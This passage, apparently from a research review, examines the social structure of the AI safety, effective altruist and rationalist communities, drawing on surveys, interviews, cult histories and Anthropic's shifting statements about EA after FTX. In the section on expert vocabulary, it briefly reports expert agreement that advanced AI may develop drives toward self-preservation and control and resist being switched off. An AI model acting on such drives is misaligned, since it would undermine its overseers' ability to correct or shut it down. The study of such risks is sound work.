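Ahmed and her colleagues worked mostly from public material, so they can show what newcomers would encounter but not how much they absorbed. Ahmed did interview people for a separate study of how alignment researchers work, which a Princeton CITP talk notice also describes. She told Overthink that most of her interviewees were very earnest and that some neither called themselves effective altruists nor believed in longtermism.

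The paper's review process was also unusual, because it appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* whose contributors reviewed each other's papers. The issue's editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that they had gathered work about power that was struggling to find a publisher. Reviewers elsewhere had objected that some of this work was too negative about the computing community or generalised too much about people. The editors thought this showed how little criticism computer scientists tolerate, but the reviewers may sometimes have been right. Burrell, who places herself roughly in the AI ethics community, had in effect organised a milder version of the review on the Alignment Forum, where people who already trust each other judge each other's work.

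None of this makes the description of the four sites wrong, and most of that description is easy to check. It matters more for the claim that this community is very influential. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and colleagues when it refers to an epistemic culture driving much of today's research and policymaking, but someone would have to study the policymakers to establish that.

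### Friends, offices and trust

Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports that most Bay Area researchers in the field have close friends, colleagues and lovers in their own office or at one of the AI companies. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take somebody he already knew, because he would have to vet a stranger. This saves a lot of time, but it may also give someone who moves to Berkeley and gets invited to dinners with researchers a better chance than an equally good candidate in Lagos.

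Training programmes give strangers another way to join. MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with mentors, received about twenty times as many applications in 2025 as in 2022 and had become nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory for newcomers, directs people without contacts to local groups, online chats and volunteers who help them find projects. These routes make it possible for more people to join, but newcomers still eventually need a mentor or organiser to vouch for them.

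Some people outside the network find its enthusiasm off-putting. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, told Transformer that academics used to be as wary of AI safety as people are of a stranger who wants to convert them. Researchers in language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability ignore their conferences and then rediscover their methods. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal who works on AI safety, once listed the reasons non-academic colleagues had given him for not publishing in the usual places: they didn't know how to write such papers, they were too busy, and they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

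Friendships and favours alone don't show that AI safety is anything more than a young specialty, because other academic fields are also close-knit. In the 1970s the sociologist Diana Crane studied mathematicians and rural sociologists and found that research specialties often have a small core of people who know each other and set the direction for everyone else. She called these cores "invisible colleges". Academics also marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for the difficulty of finding two university jobs in one place. AI safety looks more like a social movement in that people in it live together as well as work together, and many of them joined for moral reasons.

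### Who counts as an expert

In *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025) asked how effective altruists deal with established experts in three causes: tropical diseases, meat grown from animal cells, and AI safety. They combined three studies they had begun separately. For the AI part, Taillandier interviewed 46 people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology. She met them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London between 2016 and 2021, and later added 15 interviews.

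In global health, effective altruists disputed how specialists categorized diseases. The specialists call about 20 tropical diseases "neglected" to distinguish them from HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, which attract far more money. Max Dalton, who later directed the Centre for Effective Altruism but had never worked on tropical diseases, counted those three as neglected too, because they also lacked funds. This put malaria nets and deworming pills on the same scale. Otherwise effective altruists mostly left the science alone and paid for treatments that already existed.

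Effective altruists were more ambitious about cultured meat, where they funded charities, founded companies and took jobs. Some scientists resented them. One founder of a cultured meat company objected that effective altruists set up firms without relevant training, and asked, "what are your qualifications?" Another scientist in the field disliked their dogmatism but welcomed their money.

Open Philanthropy decided that AI safety had no established experts to defer to. Holden Karnofsky had earlier declined to recommend a grant to MIRI, although he agreed with many of its controversial views. He said his own intuitions counted for little because he knew so little about AI, and that few of the people who should have known more about AI had endorsed MIRI's work. By 2016 he had changed his mind and held that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI,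 and that nobody had clearly thought harder about them than Nick Bostrom or some of MIRI's staff.

The episode fits what Thomas Gieryn calls expansion in his theory of boundary work, though Taillandier and her co-authors do not use that theory. A funder with no background in AI declared that nobody was working in an area and then paid people to work in it. Computer scientists might have said that the area belonged to them.

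But Karnofsky may simply have been right. Someone who is good at building AI systems has not necessarily studied what would happen if those systems became much more capable than people, and in 2011 very few AI professors had. He also cited Bostrom's book and a 2015 open letter from the Future of Life Institute as the evidence that persuaded him. Many prominent AI researchers signed the letter, which provided some of the endorsements he had earlier found missing. He changed his view when the evidence changed, which is some reason to think the disagreement was honest.

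The interviewees knew that their credentials were weak. One pointed out that hedge fund analysts had started GiveWell, philosophers had started Giving What We Can and Eliezer Yudkowsky had dropped out of high school, and concluded, "So, everybody is self-taught." This person thought the critics had a point but that members had largely made up for their weak credentials. A computer science student said that the arguments about AI had at first seemed to contradict what he knew about machine learning. He accepted them after thinking about population ethics, which asks how much future people matter. A computer science professor told Taillandier that a better person might spend more time on AI safety, but that doing so would lose him his funding and leave him able to support fewer students.

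In those years, joining often did some harm to people's careers, which probably kept out anyone who cared little about the cause. That has changed. Saphra told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" among students, and a newcomer in 2026 may join for the money or because the work is interesting. Taillandier's interviews are therefore better evidence about the people who built the community than about those joining it now.

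Her interviewees also disagreed with their leaders. A researcher at Open Philanthropy thought the movement's leaders had moved towards existential risk and felt out of touch with other members. A fellow at Bostrom's institute hoped that longtermism was "not the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Taillandier and colleagues conclude that effective altruists have never agreed on whose welfare matters most and often doubt their own calculations. They quote only a few people on each point, so it is hard to tell how common such doubts were.

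### Groups that turned abusive or violent

Outsiders often use the word "cult" when they talk about rationalists, and rationalists sometimes do too. In August 2025, the rationalist Ozy Brennan published *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* in *Asterisk*, a magazine that many rationalists and effective altruists read. The article draws on ten interviews with people who had been associated with the community's most troubled groups, and on conversations with people who remembered the community's early days. Brennan's interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend.

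It focuses on three groups. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival whose members used a role-playing game as a guide to life, and whose leader faces accusations of rape. Leverage Research set out to build a complete theory of psychology. Some of its staff came to believe in demons, and its factions fought each other with occult rituals. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have been linked to six violent deaths.

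Members had distanced themselves from the Zizians well before most of the violence. In November 2019, several Zizians blocked the entrance to a site in the California woods where the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches rationalist thinking techniques, was holding a reunion. Police arrested four of them. So when reporters described the killings as rationalist violence, members could answer that the group had been their enemy for years.

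Brennan places much of the cause of the disaster inside the rationalist community, whereas Gieryn's theory predicts that people in this position will tell the public that the cause lies outside their field. Yudkowsky's early essays, known as the Sequences, seemed to promise an art of thinking that would make readers brilliant and let them help decide the future of humanity. According to Brennan, some people who come for this want an authority to remake them, and are disappointed to find ordinary people with ordinary advice. Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing goals even by unusual means. How useful these habits are depends on whether the person's beliefs are right.

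Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that in their cases the beliefs came first, whereas scholars of abusive groups often treat doctrine as incidental and look for sleep deprivation, isolation and a manipulative leader. The Zizians had argued for years for an obscure version of decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally) under which one should always escalate when threatened. A man accused of murdering a witness against several of them seems to have had little contact with the group beyond reading its leader's blog. If that is correct, somebody can adopt a group's beliefs and act on them without the personal relationships that Alberto Melucci thought a collective identity needs. In Melucci's terms, the man had taken no part in the bargaining among members, though he shared their ideology and perhaps felt that he belonged.

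Brennan distinguishes healthier groups from damaged ones by how their members spent their time. Members of the healthier groups learned to program, wrote papers or otherwise had to deal with the outside world. At Benton House, the first rationalist group house, one resident learned to drive and got a programming job. In the damaged groups, people spent hours discussing psychology, often each other's. One person remembered ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let comrades down. Brennan finds the same difference within Leverage, where teams with practical aims, such as one that launched a cryptocurrency, did better than teams that analysed each other's minds.

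This is more useful than a list of banned names, but the evidence has gaps. Brennan knew which groups had gone wrong before asking about daily life in them, and people who have left a bad group may remember it as stranger than it was. Nobody from inside the Zizians took part. Brennan also did not compare rationalists with other subcultures of a similar size, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, but that their dysfunction is more interesting.

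Members of Leverage kept having to justify or apologise for their work at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer of them. This made their isolation worse and left them with fewer friends who could tell them that their beliefs had become strange. Brennan advises rationalists to stay friends with people in such groups and not make them defend the group. A community worried about its reputation would naturally draw a firmer boundary instead, cutting them off as early and publicly as possible.

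Some of the remaining advice is about AI safety. Brennan describes people who believe AI may soon kill everyone but lack the skills or health to do anything about it, and who then attach themselves to whatever project will take them. Brennan asks members to be honest about how few jobs there are and to stop treating people who can't get one as uncool. When everyone admires the same few careers, people who can't enter them may feel that they don't fully belong.

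### The norm against labels

Members of this community are wary of declaring that they belong to it. Paul Graham, co-founder of the start-up investor Y Combinator, made the classic argument for this caution in his 2009 essay *Keep Your Identity Small*. He thought that arguments about politics and religion go nowhere because people treat their opinions as part of who they are, and he advised readers to let as few things as possible into their identity. In a footnote he allowed a possible exception for "scientist", because calling yourself one doesn't commit you to a particular belief. Rationalists had reason to like this advice, since they were already trying to notice their biases. Many call themselves "aspiring rationalists" or avoid the word altogether.

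Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, made a similar case in a 2014 post titled *Effective Altruism is a Question (not an ideology)*. She argued that feminists have answered the question of whether men and women should be equal, whereas effective altruism is the question of how to do the most good with the resources one has. On this view, causes such as malaria or AI safety are only the current best guesses, so someone could abandon all of them and remain just as much an effective altruist.

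Someone who asks the question, however, assumes that different kinds of good are comparable and that more is better. Many people who devote their lives to one village or one church would reject both assumptions. A group that asks the same question for fifteen years, with the same few donors paying for the research, also tends to accumulate standard answers, and newcomers can usually tell which ones are popular.

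People seem able to build a shared identity around refusing to claim one. Melucci's theory requires relationships, emotional investment and a continuing argument about aims, but not a name. Rationalists even have ceremonies. In 2011 Raymond Arnold began holding a winter solstice gathering in New York, with songs about astronomy, death and human progress, and rationalists in several other cities now hold their own. Refusing the label can itself become a sign of membership, since one of the first things newcomers learn is not to call themselves rationalists too proudly.

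The norm weakens solidarity, because members of a group that prizes independent thought can find it embarrassing to say they agree. Yudkowsky complained in 2009 that rationalists were good at voicing disagreement but bad at voicing support. During one of his institute's fundraising drives, people who had decided not to give explained why on a mailing list while donors kept quiet, so readers could easily conclude that nobody was giving.

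Outsiders may reasonably suspect that the norm is convenient, because it lets everyone avoid answering for what members do. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had seen forum users advise each other to omit or play down a project's links to effective altruism. She would like the kind of disclosure readers expect of industry-funded research. Practice varies, though. Transformer names its main funder in the article about insularity, and Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's family ties when it announced its grant to OpenAI.

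In 2019, during fieldwork in China, Ahmed also knew people from the Bay Area who wore effective altruist clothing but told her that they didn't really identify as effective altruists and just liked the community. They were clearly not hiding the association, and embarrassment about Bankman-Fried cannot explain what they said, because FTX collapsed three years later. They may have disagreed with some of the ideas, or felt that they gave too little to deserve the name, like the menstrual activists who told Chris Bobel that they weren't real activists. The term "EA-adjacent" covers all of these people.

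Each reading is true of some people. The norm predates the scandal and people follow it among friends, which suggests that many hold it sincerely. But advice to leave a funder's philosophy off a web page is boundary work, regardless of Graham's argument about clear thinking.

### One community or several

Kevin Frazier, the law professor who thinks the community is impossible to define precisely, cites Ahmed and colleagues on its influence but describes its composition differently. He points out that its members live in many countries, come from computer science, law, philosophy and biology, and include people who would lose money if governments regulated AI strictly. He thinks this variety makes it hard to dismiss them as insular. However, one of his examples is the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who has mocked fears of superintelligent machines for years, and few of the people in Berkeley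 would recognise a community that includes him as their own.

Interviews with people whom everyone would count as members give better evidence of disagreement. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer from the research non-profit FAR.AI asked 17 AI safety experts how things might go wrong and what to do. The most common fear was the traditional one, that AI systems with the wrong goals take control. But more of the experts objected to the standard views than the interviewer had expected, and some worried more about inequality, collapsing institutions or people gradually losing influence. Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, said that the community had quite possibly harmed the world.

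They also disagreed about what the community had done wrong. Some found it too theoretical, too insular and too fond of extreme positions, such as a pause in AI development. Others thought it too close to the leading AI companies, too deferential and too slow to take up policy. One reader noticed that the complaints seemed to come from two groups, each criticizing the other. The seventeen people were not chosen at random, so their answers cannot show how large each group is.

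Disagreement by itself doesn't refute Ahmed and colleagues, since Melucci expects members of a movement to argue about ends and means. But the complaint about theory is important because an epistemic community is supposed to share ways of judging knowledge. Someone who thinks the field has relied far too much on abstract argument and someone who regards those arguments as its main achievement do not agree on what counts as evidence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has likewise called the enthusiasm for a popular kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blamed it on the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and certain grantmakers.

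Members do not agree on what AI safety covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) prefer the simplest definition, that a project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. This would include work on bias and privacy, and therefore much of AI ethics. They find that researchers and organisations often talk as though the field were narrower, for example by defining it in terms of future catastrophes.

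The evidence fits a single social network better than a single epistemic community. The same offices, funders, forums and training programmes connect people who disagree about theory, the AI companies and what the field is for. It is harder to judge from these interviews whether they also feel like a "we". The experts readily answered FAR.AI's questions about what "the AI safety community" should be doing and where it had gone wrong, but those questions presupposed that such a community existed.

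## Surveys of identification, trust and the EA label

Researchers have mostly asked people how satisfied they are with effective altruism, which of its organisations they trust, whether they still use its name, and how well they know the vocabulary of AI safety. These questions are related to whether people in AI safety feel like a "we", but they don't measure it directly. Most respondents were effective altruists in general, and only some of them worked on AI.

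### Satisfaction and trust after FTX

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, runs the EA Survey, which anyone involved in effective altruism can fill in online. The 2022 edition was already open when FTX collapsed, so Rethink Priorities could compare answers from before and after the news. In December it worked with the Centre for Effective Altruism to add questions about the crisis, which 1,312 people answered.

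Respondents rated their satisfaction with the EA community from 1 to 10. They remembered being about half a point more satisfied at the start of November than they were in December. The ratings people gave at the time also fell. Highly engaged people tend to fill in the survey early, which could produce an apparent decline even if nobody changed their mind, but satisfaction fell at every level of engagement.

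The FTX crisis damaged respondents' trust in institutions much more than their belief in EA's ideas. Among those who answered, 58% said the crisis had given them concerns about central organisations such as Open Philanthropy, 55% about the community and its norms, and 25% about EA's principles or philosophy. In Polletta and Jasper's terms, quite a few effective altruists seem to have kept the ideology while losing some of the identity. Most still trusted the main organisations, but 31% had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, not counting anyone employed by FTX or Alameda.

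Rethink Priorities asked about satisfaction again in the winter of 2023–24, in a smaller follow-up, and then in the full EA Survey of 2024.

| When | Who answered | Mean satisfaction (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Full EA Survey | 7.26 |
| 2022 | Full EA Survey of 3,567 people, before and after the collapse | 7.16 |
| Late 2022 | Only those who answered after the collapse | 6.99 |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | Follow-up survey of 398 people | 6.77 |
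| 2024 | Full EA Survey of 2,078 people | 7.11 |

The apparent recovery from 6.77 to 7.11 after the dip is doubtful, because it could reflect who answered. Rethink Priorities recruited the 398 people by emailing earlier respondents who had agreed to further contact and by posting on the Effective Altruism Forum, while the full surveys recruit through more channels. Among the 398, those who came through the email were more satisfied than the others.

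The evidence for the decline during 2023 is better. Rethink Priorities could match some of the 398 respondents to their own answers from late 2022, and this group's satisfaction had fallen by about 0.4 points, though the margin of error was almost as large as the drop. The same people remembered being less satisfied after the collapse than they had reported at the time (6.9 against 7.4). They may have been thinking of a low point some weeks later, when more was known about the fraud, or they may have misremembered. Either way, the half-point drop that people recalled in December 2022 is only a rough estimate.

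The full surveys of 2022 and 2024 are easier to compare, and the difference between them is not statistically significant. However, many of the 2022 answers date from before the collapse, and 42% fewer people took part in 2024. People who have left the movement in disgust seldom fill in its surveys. Newcomers are also happier than veterans. In 2024, people who had joined that year gave an average rating of 7.55, compared with 6.25 among those involved since before 2010. The average can therefore stay level even if many unhappy veterans leave and happier newcomers replace them.

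Satisfaction is also a poor measure of identification, since people complain about groups they would never leave. In the 2022 survey, recent recruits were more satisfied than earlier ones but less likely to expect to stay. The share of respondents who thought they would probably still be involved in three years barely changed, from 84% in 2022 to 86% in 2024. Asking whether people expect to stay comes closer to measuring what Melucci meant by emotional investment, but it also misses those who had already left.

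Trust in Open Philanthropy and the Centre for Effective Altruism fell slightly between December 2022 and the follow-up. Respondents trusted the Centre much less than they trusted Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours. Forty-one percent agreed that effective altruism had "a vacuum of leadership", and 22% disagreed.

FTX was by then only one of many complaints about effective altruism. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they were dissatisfied, 13% of the 304 who wrote an answer named FTX as a very important reason. More of them (22%) objected to how the movement chose its causes, and 16% specifically thought it paid too much attention to AI, existential risk or longtermism.

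### Who stopped saying "EA"

In December 2022, 38% of respondents said they were less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism because of FTX. A year later, 31% of the 398 respondents said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its projects or ideas. This is the most direct survey evidence that people avoid the label. Only 6% had permanently stopped promoting EA projects or ideas, and about 3% had stopped donating. People who had dropped both the name and the ideas would probably not have answered, so the true percentages are likely higher.

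One question was about how people expected to behave and the other was about what they had done, so the fall from 38% to 31% does not mean that people were returning to the name. In the 2024 survey, which used different wording again, 53% of respondents rated their comfort with telling others about their involvement above the midpoint, so nearly half of a fairly committed group were neutral or uncomfortable. But 70% said they would be comfortable bringing a friend to EA spaces. Perhaps they worried less about what a friend would think of the people than about what a stranger would think of the name. Rethink Priorities had not asked either question before, so nobody knows whether the answers would have been different in 2021.

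In December 2022, the more priority respondents gave to AI and other existential risks, the less likely they were to say they would distance themselves from effective altruism, even though Bankman-Fried's foundation had paid for so much AI safety work. Distancing was more common among people who favoured causes such as global poverty. People who favoured longtermist causes also had more trust in Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours and were less concerned about the community generally. Many people in AI safety seem to have still felt part of effective altruism, at least in the first weeks after FTX collapsed. The average could hide a minority for whom the name was already a problem, such as people who had to deal with politicians.

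Participation in EA does not necessarily fall when fewer people use the label. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) reported that engagement with its programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025, after moderate declines in the previous two years, and that it had held its largest conference ever. Some attendees presumably call themselves "EA-adjacent". CEA was reporting on its own growth targets, but attendance is fairly easy to count.

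### Dropping the brand and keeping the ideas

The Meta Coordination Forum is an invitation-only meeting for people who run effective altruism's central organisations. Before the 2023 meeting, its organisers sent a questionnaire to 54 AI safety experts at OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI, Open Philanthropy and similar places, and 19 replied. Justen, Base and Li, who worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, analysed the answers.

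Most of the experts agreed that EA-branded organisations should drop the brand if they want to contribute to AI safety. Most also thought that, among equally talented people, engaging with effective altruism made someone's AI safety work better. The 14 people who answered that question gave an average of 4.9, apparently on a seven-point scale with 4 as neutral. They credited effective altruism with good habits of reasoning, sensible priorities and a willingness to take risks seriously. Their criticisms included an association with cults and a tendency to steer promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work.

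These two answers help distinguish between the theories. The experts mostly wanted newcomers to keep learning from effective altruism but organisations to stop using its name publicly. People who had stopped identifying with the movement would have little reason to recommend spending time with its members, while people whose identity depended on the name would want to keep it. The answers are what one would expect if the name mattered mainly to outsiders, which fits Gieryn's theory. But separating the movement from its name could also be one of the compartments that Melucci expected a group under strain to create.

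But the experts may have had a more straightforward reason. Those who worked on governance agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people who are "not into EA", as global health and animal welfare already do. A computer scientist who wants to test models for dangerous abilities may not want to join a movement with views on malaria nets and chicken welfare, and an organisation with "effective altruism" in its name seems to expect her to. When asked how people outside the movement who did important AI safety work saw it, the experts were evenly split between favourable and unfavourable, with several neutral. Their answers would probably have been less favourable if fear of a bad reputation were the whole explanation.

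The sample of 19 people is very small, and Justen and colleagues warn that it reflects the opinions of experts whom the Centre's experienced staff know well. Experts who think effective altruism makes people's work worse are less likely to be among them. The two majorities may also consist of different people. A bare majority of 19 is ten and a bare majority of 14 is eight, so it is possible, though unlikely, that nobody held both views. Only the individual answers could rule this out. All 19 replied before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that November, an event that gave people in AI safety another reason to think about the brand.

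Of the forum's 45 invitees, 41 answered many of the same questions. They also wanted more people from outside effective altruism in AI safety (an average of 5.7 out of 7) and separate student groups for the two at leading universities (5.4). They were much less sure about trying to make some EA principles a core part of the field (4.6). One invitee wanted effective altruism to take responsibility for its history, including FTX, and worried that people would move to AI safety for bad reasons. At least one of the movement's leaders therefore saw a risk that separating the two, even for good reasons, would also help people avoid blame.

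Aldred (2025), in *Community Polls for the Community*, put the leaders' questions to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. A settings mistake closed most of the polls within two days, so the voters were whoever happened to be on the site then, and their comments are more useful than their votes. One voter agreed in principle that AI safety outreach should leave out EA ideas, but feared that a field without them would care about human survival and neglect suffering, including that of digital minds. Another thought everyone in AI safety should adopt habits such as paying attention to the scale of a problem, but that it was not worth trying to insert them into the field. A third warned that without continued investment in the EA movement, fields such as AI safety would lose their moral clarity and their supply of talent.

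These people disagree about what AI safety is for, and a poll about branding can easily hide that. If the aim is only to prevent a catastrophe, effective altruism is one source of recruits among several, and the field can do without effective altruism's name and most of its philosophy. If the aim is also to make the future good for every being that can suffer, somebody has to keep arguing for that. Aldred also asked whether about three of the roughly thirty people invited to the leaders' forum should be independent of its usual organisations, and one reader liked the idea because such people would have different vested interests.

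### What members believe about each other

A shared identity requires members to have some common idea of what their group is like, but that idea can be wrong. In early 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. Respondents first gave their own views on a series of statements and later predicted their community's views.

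AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that effective altruists and alignment researchers both overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence, the effective altruists by a factor of about 2.5 and the alignment researchers by less. Respondents also underestimated how much their peers valued hard work, collaboration and getting on with people. AE Studio advises employers and grantmakers to treat intelligence as necessary but not sufficient.

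It is unclear which set of answers to believe. People may give the respectable answer about their own values and a more candid one about other people's. If so, the predictions better show how people get ahead in these communities, while the stated values describe how members would like to be. Records of who gets hired or funded would help settle this. Either way, a newcomer who believes that everyone admires brilliance will try to look brilliant.

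The alignment researchers made other mistakes about each other. Most did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. Most also did not see work on alignment as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, but they thought their colleagues would. However, they were very good at predicting which research directions their colleagues found promising. This makes sense if people constantly discuss research agendas but infer their colleagues' other views from the community's reputation. Only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more.

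AE Studio also asked how the typical alignment researcher differed from laypeople, other researchers and "the typical EA/rationalist type". Respondents described alignment researchers as more technical and more practically engaged with AI than effective altruists and rationalists. This is the closest these surveys come to showing that alignment researchers see themselves as a distinct group. However, the question invited people to name differences, and AE Studio used a language model to summarise the replies. Respondents who think they are more technical than the average effective altruist may also be effective altruists themselves.

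The two samples differed in other respects. Men outnumbered women by about nine to one among the alignment researchers and two to one among the effective altruists. About 55% of the alignment researchers and 80% of the effective altruists called themselves politically progressive. The effective altruists valued compassion more than the researchers did, and liberty less. But AE Studio had defined its effective altruists as people not involved in technical alignment work, so the comparison can't be used to estimate how many people belong to both groups.

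That definition also affects another of its findings, that the effective altruists rated AI risk as less promising than global health or animal welfare but expected their community to put it at the top. Including alignment researchers would probably have narrowed the gap between actual and expected ratings. However, Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* finds that AI risk and animal welfare are the only causes to have risen steadily in priority since the EA Survey first included them.

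People in the field are still unsure what their colleagues believe. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) write in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* that people they spoke to had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stood. They began polling Effective Altruism Forum readers every month, and for the July poll they also recruited a panel of 14 alignment researchers for comparison. The panel included Jeff Sebo, a philosopher best known for his work on animals and the moral status of AI, and Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog many rationalists read. Many machine learning researchers would not expect either to be described as an alignment researcher.

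### Vocabulary as a sign of membership

Members of a field can often recognise each other by the words they use. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey in which 111 AI experts rated how familiar they were with four terms from AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about one in ten replied.

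Nearly half of the experts (47%) knew the alignment problem well or fairly well. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 21% for instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as not being switched off. Only 8% knew much about coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. Another 16% or so knew a little about instrumental convergence, although Field's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.

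Vocabulary distinguishes members of the community from outsiders better than beliefs do. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 51% agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The second statement is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, so many of the experts accepted something like the idea without knowing the term. They would appear sympathetic to AI safety in an opinion poll, but people at a Berkeley office would soon notice in conversation that they had not read the same things.

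Every specialty has words that outsiders don't know. In the same sample, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in statistics and machine learning. So a person who recognises "scalable oversight" may only have read the relevant papers. Knowing the term "coherent extrapolated volition" is probably a better sign of membership, because few people use it in current research and someone who knows it has most likely spent time on LessWrong or with people who have.

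Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the literature than from disagreement with it. Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). It could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field gave each respondent a short passage, such as an excerpt from Stuart Russell on the dangers of AI, and it hardly changed anyone's views. This result doesn't support his explanation, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

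Field's comparison with safety researchers is less reliable than it looks. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The average ratings he reports for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so he probably had answers from seven people.

### The people nobody asked

In February 2026 the organisers of an invitation-only summit on existential risk polled attendees, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers described them as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that the guests came from one cluster of opinion, which he guessed represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field, and that they had read memos by some of its most prominent members before the event. Another critic listed groups that deserved separate attention, including MIRI's circle, campaigners for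 a pause, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic's staff. One attendee thought about half of these groups had been decently represented. A third critic added that people who worry about AI's present harms tend to call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit with "existential" in its name.

The organisers had asked guests about the probability of catastrophe, the arrival of advanced AI and where money should go, but not what they called themselves. No other survey in 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked people who work in AI safety whether they identify as effective altruists or rationalists. LessWrong's roughly annual census comes closest on the rationalist side, since it asks about the site's own community and neighbouring ones. But it samples the site's readers, most of whom may not work in AI safety, and its organiser has had to encourage people who consider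 themselves merely rationalist-adjacent to fill it in.

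## Public statements about effective altruism after FTX

Many people who stopped saying "EA" after FTX collapsed but kept promoting the movement's ideas call themselves "EA-adjacent", meaning they are close to effective altruism but decline the label. The phrase is older than the scandal, and some people use it literally. One person in their forties discovered the movement by reading about FTX, has since read its main writers, and gives 5% of their income to charities it favours. But they have serious doubts about utilitarianism and have never been to an EA conference, so "adjacent" seems about right. The term seems less apt for someone who signed the movement's giving pledge before almost anyone else, or who married one of its leaders.

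Public statements are a poor guide to what people feel, but they have dates, and anyone can compare them with what the same people did, funded and told their friends.

### Anthropic's answers

Before FTX collapsed, Anthropic's founders spoke fairly freely about their ties to effective altruism. On a podcast in March 2022, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, described her brother Dario as "a very early GiveWell fan", from about 2007 or 2008.

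Public statements about effective altruism became more guarded after FTX collapsed. Shultz recounts that in July 2023 Dario Amodei told a New York Times podcast that he didn't consider himself an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". The next year, Perrigo's Time profile *Inside Anthropic* quoted a company spokesperson who said that neither Dario nor his sister Daniela had ever personally identified as an effective altruist, but that both were "clearly sympathetic to some of the ideas". The change from "a lot of it" to "some of the ideas" is a small retreat, and it may only reflect the change of speaker.

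In March 2025, people at Anthropic spoke much less warmly about effective altruism than before. Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and did not "identify with that terminology", which seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined Anthropic early, said she had met effective altruists there, but "it's not a theme of the organization or anything".

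Two months before that article, Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had joined Anthropic to work on its safety policy. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic had not announced the hiring. However, Karnofsky had listed the job on his LinkedIn page, and Anthropic confirmed it to reporters.

Anthropic has other ties to effective altruism. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and Askell was the 67th. Askell used to be married to William MacAskill, wrote her doctoral thesis on how ethics should deal with infinite amounts of value, and still mentioned the pledge on her website in 2025. Anthropic's early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on AI risk. Perrigo puts FTX's investment at $500 million.

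Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors. In March 2025 the trustees were Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism; Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell; and Kanika Bahl, whose charity GiveWell had supported for years.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In *My donation for 2009 (guest post from Dario Amodei)*, Amodei (2010) compared two charities much as an effective altruist would, but the movement did not get its name until 2011. Bahl worked in global health before the movement existed, and accepting money from effective altruists does not make a charity part of the movement. A pledge signed more than ten years ago does not show what someone believes now.

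More recently, all seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put each pledge at roughly $5.4 billion before the company went public, or $37.8 billion in total, nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving has granted in its history. If the founders kept the same shares of a company worth a trillion dollars, the total would be about $100 billion. Anthropic itself has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a "public benefit" fund (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The founders could give all of their pledged money to causes that effective altruists don't care about, but few other groups of executives have promised to give away so much so early.

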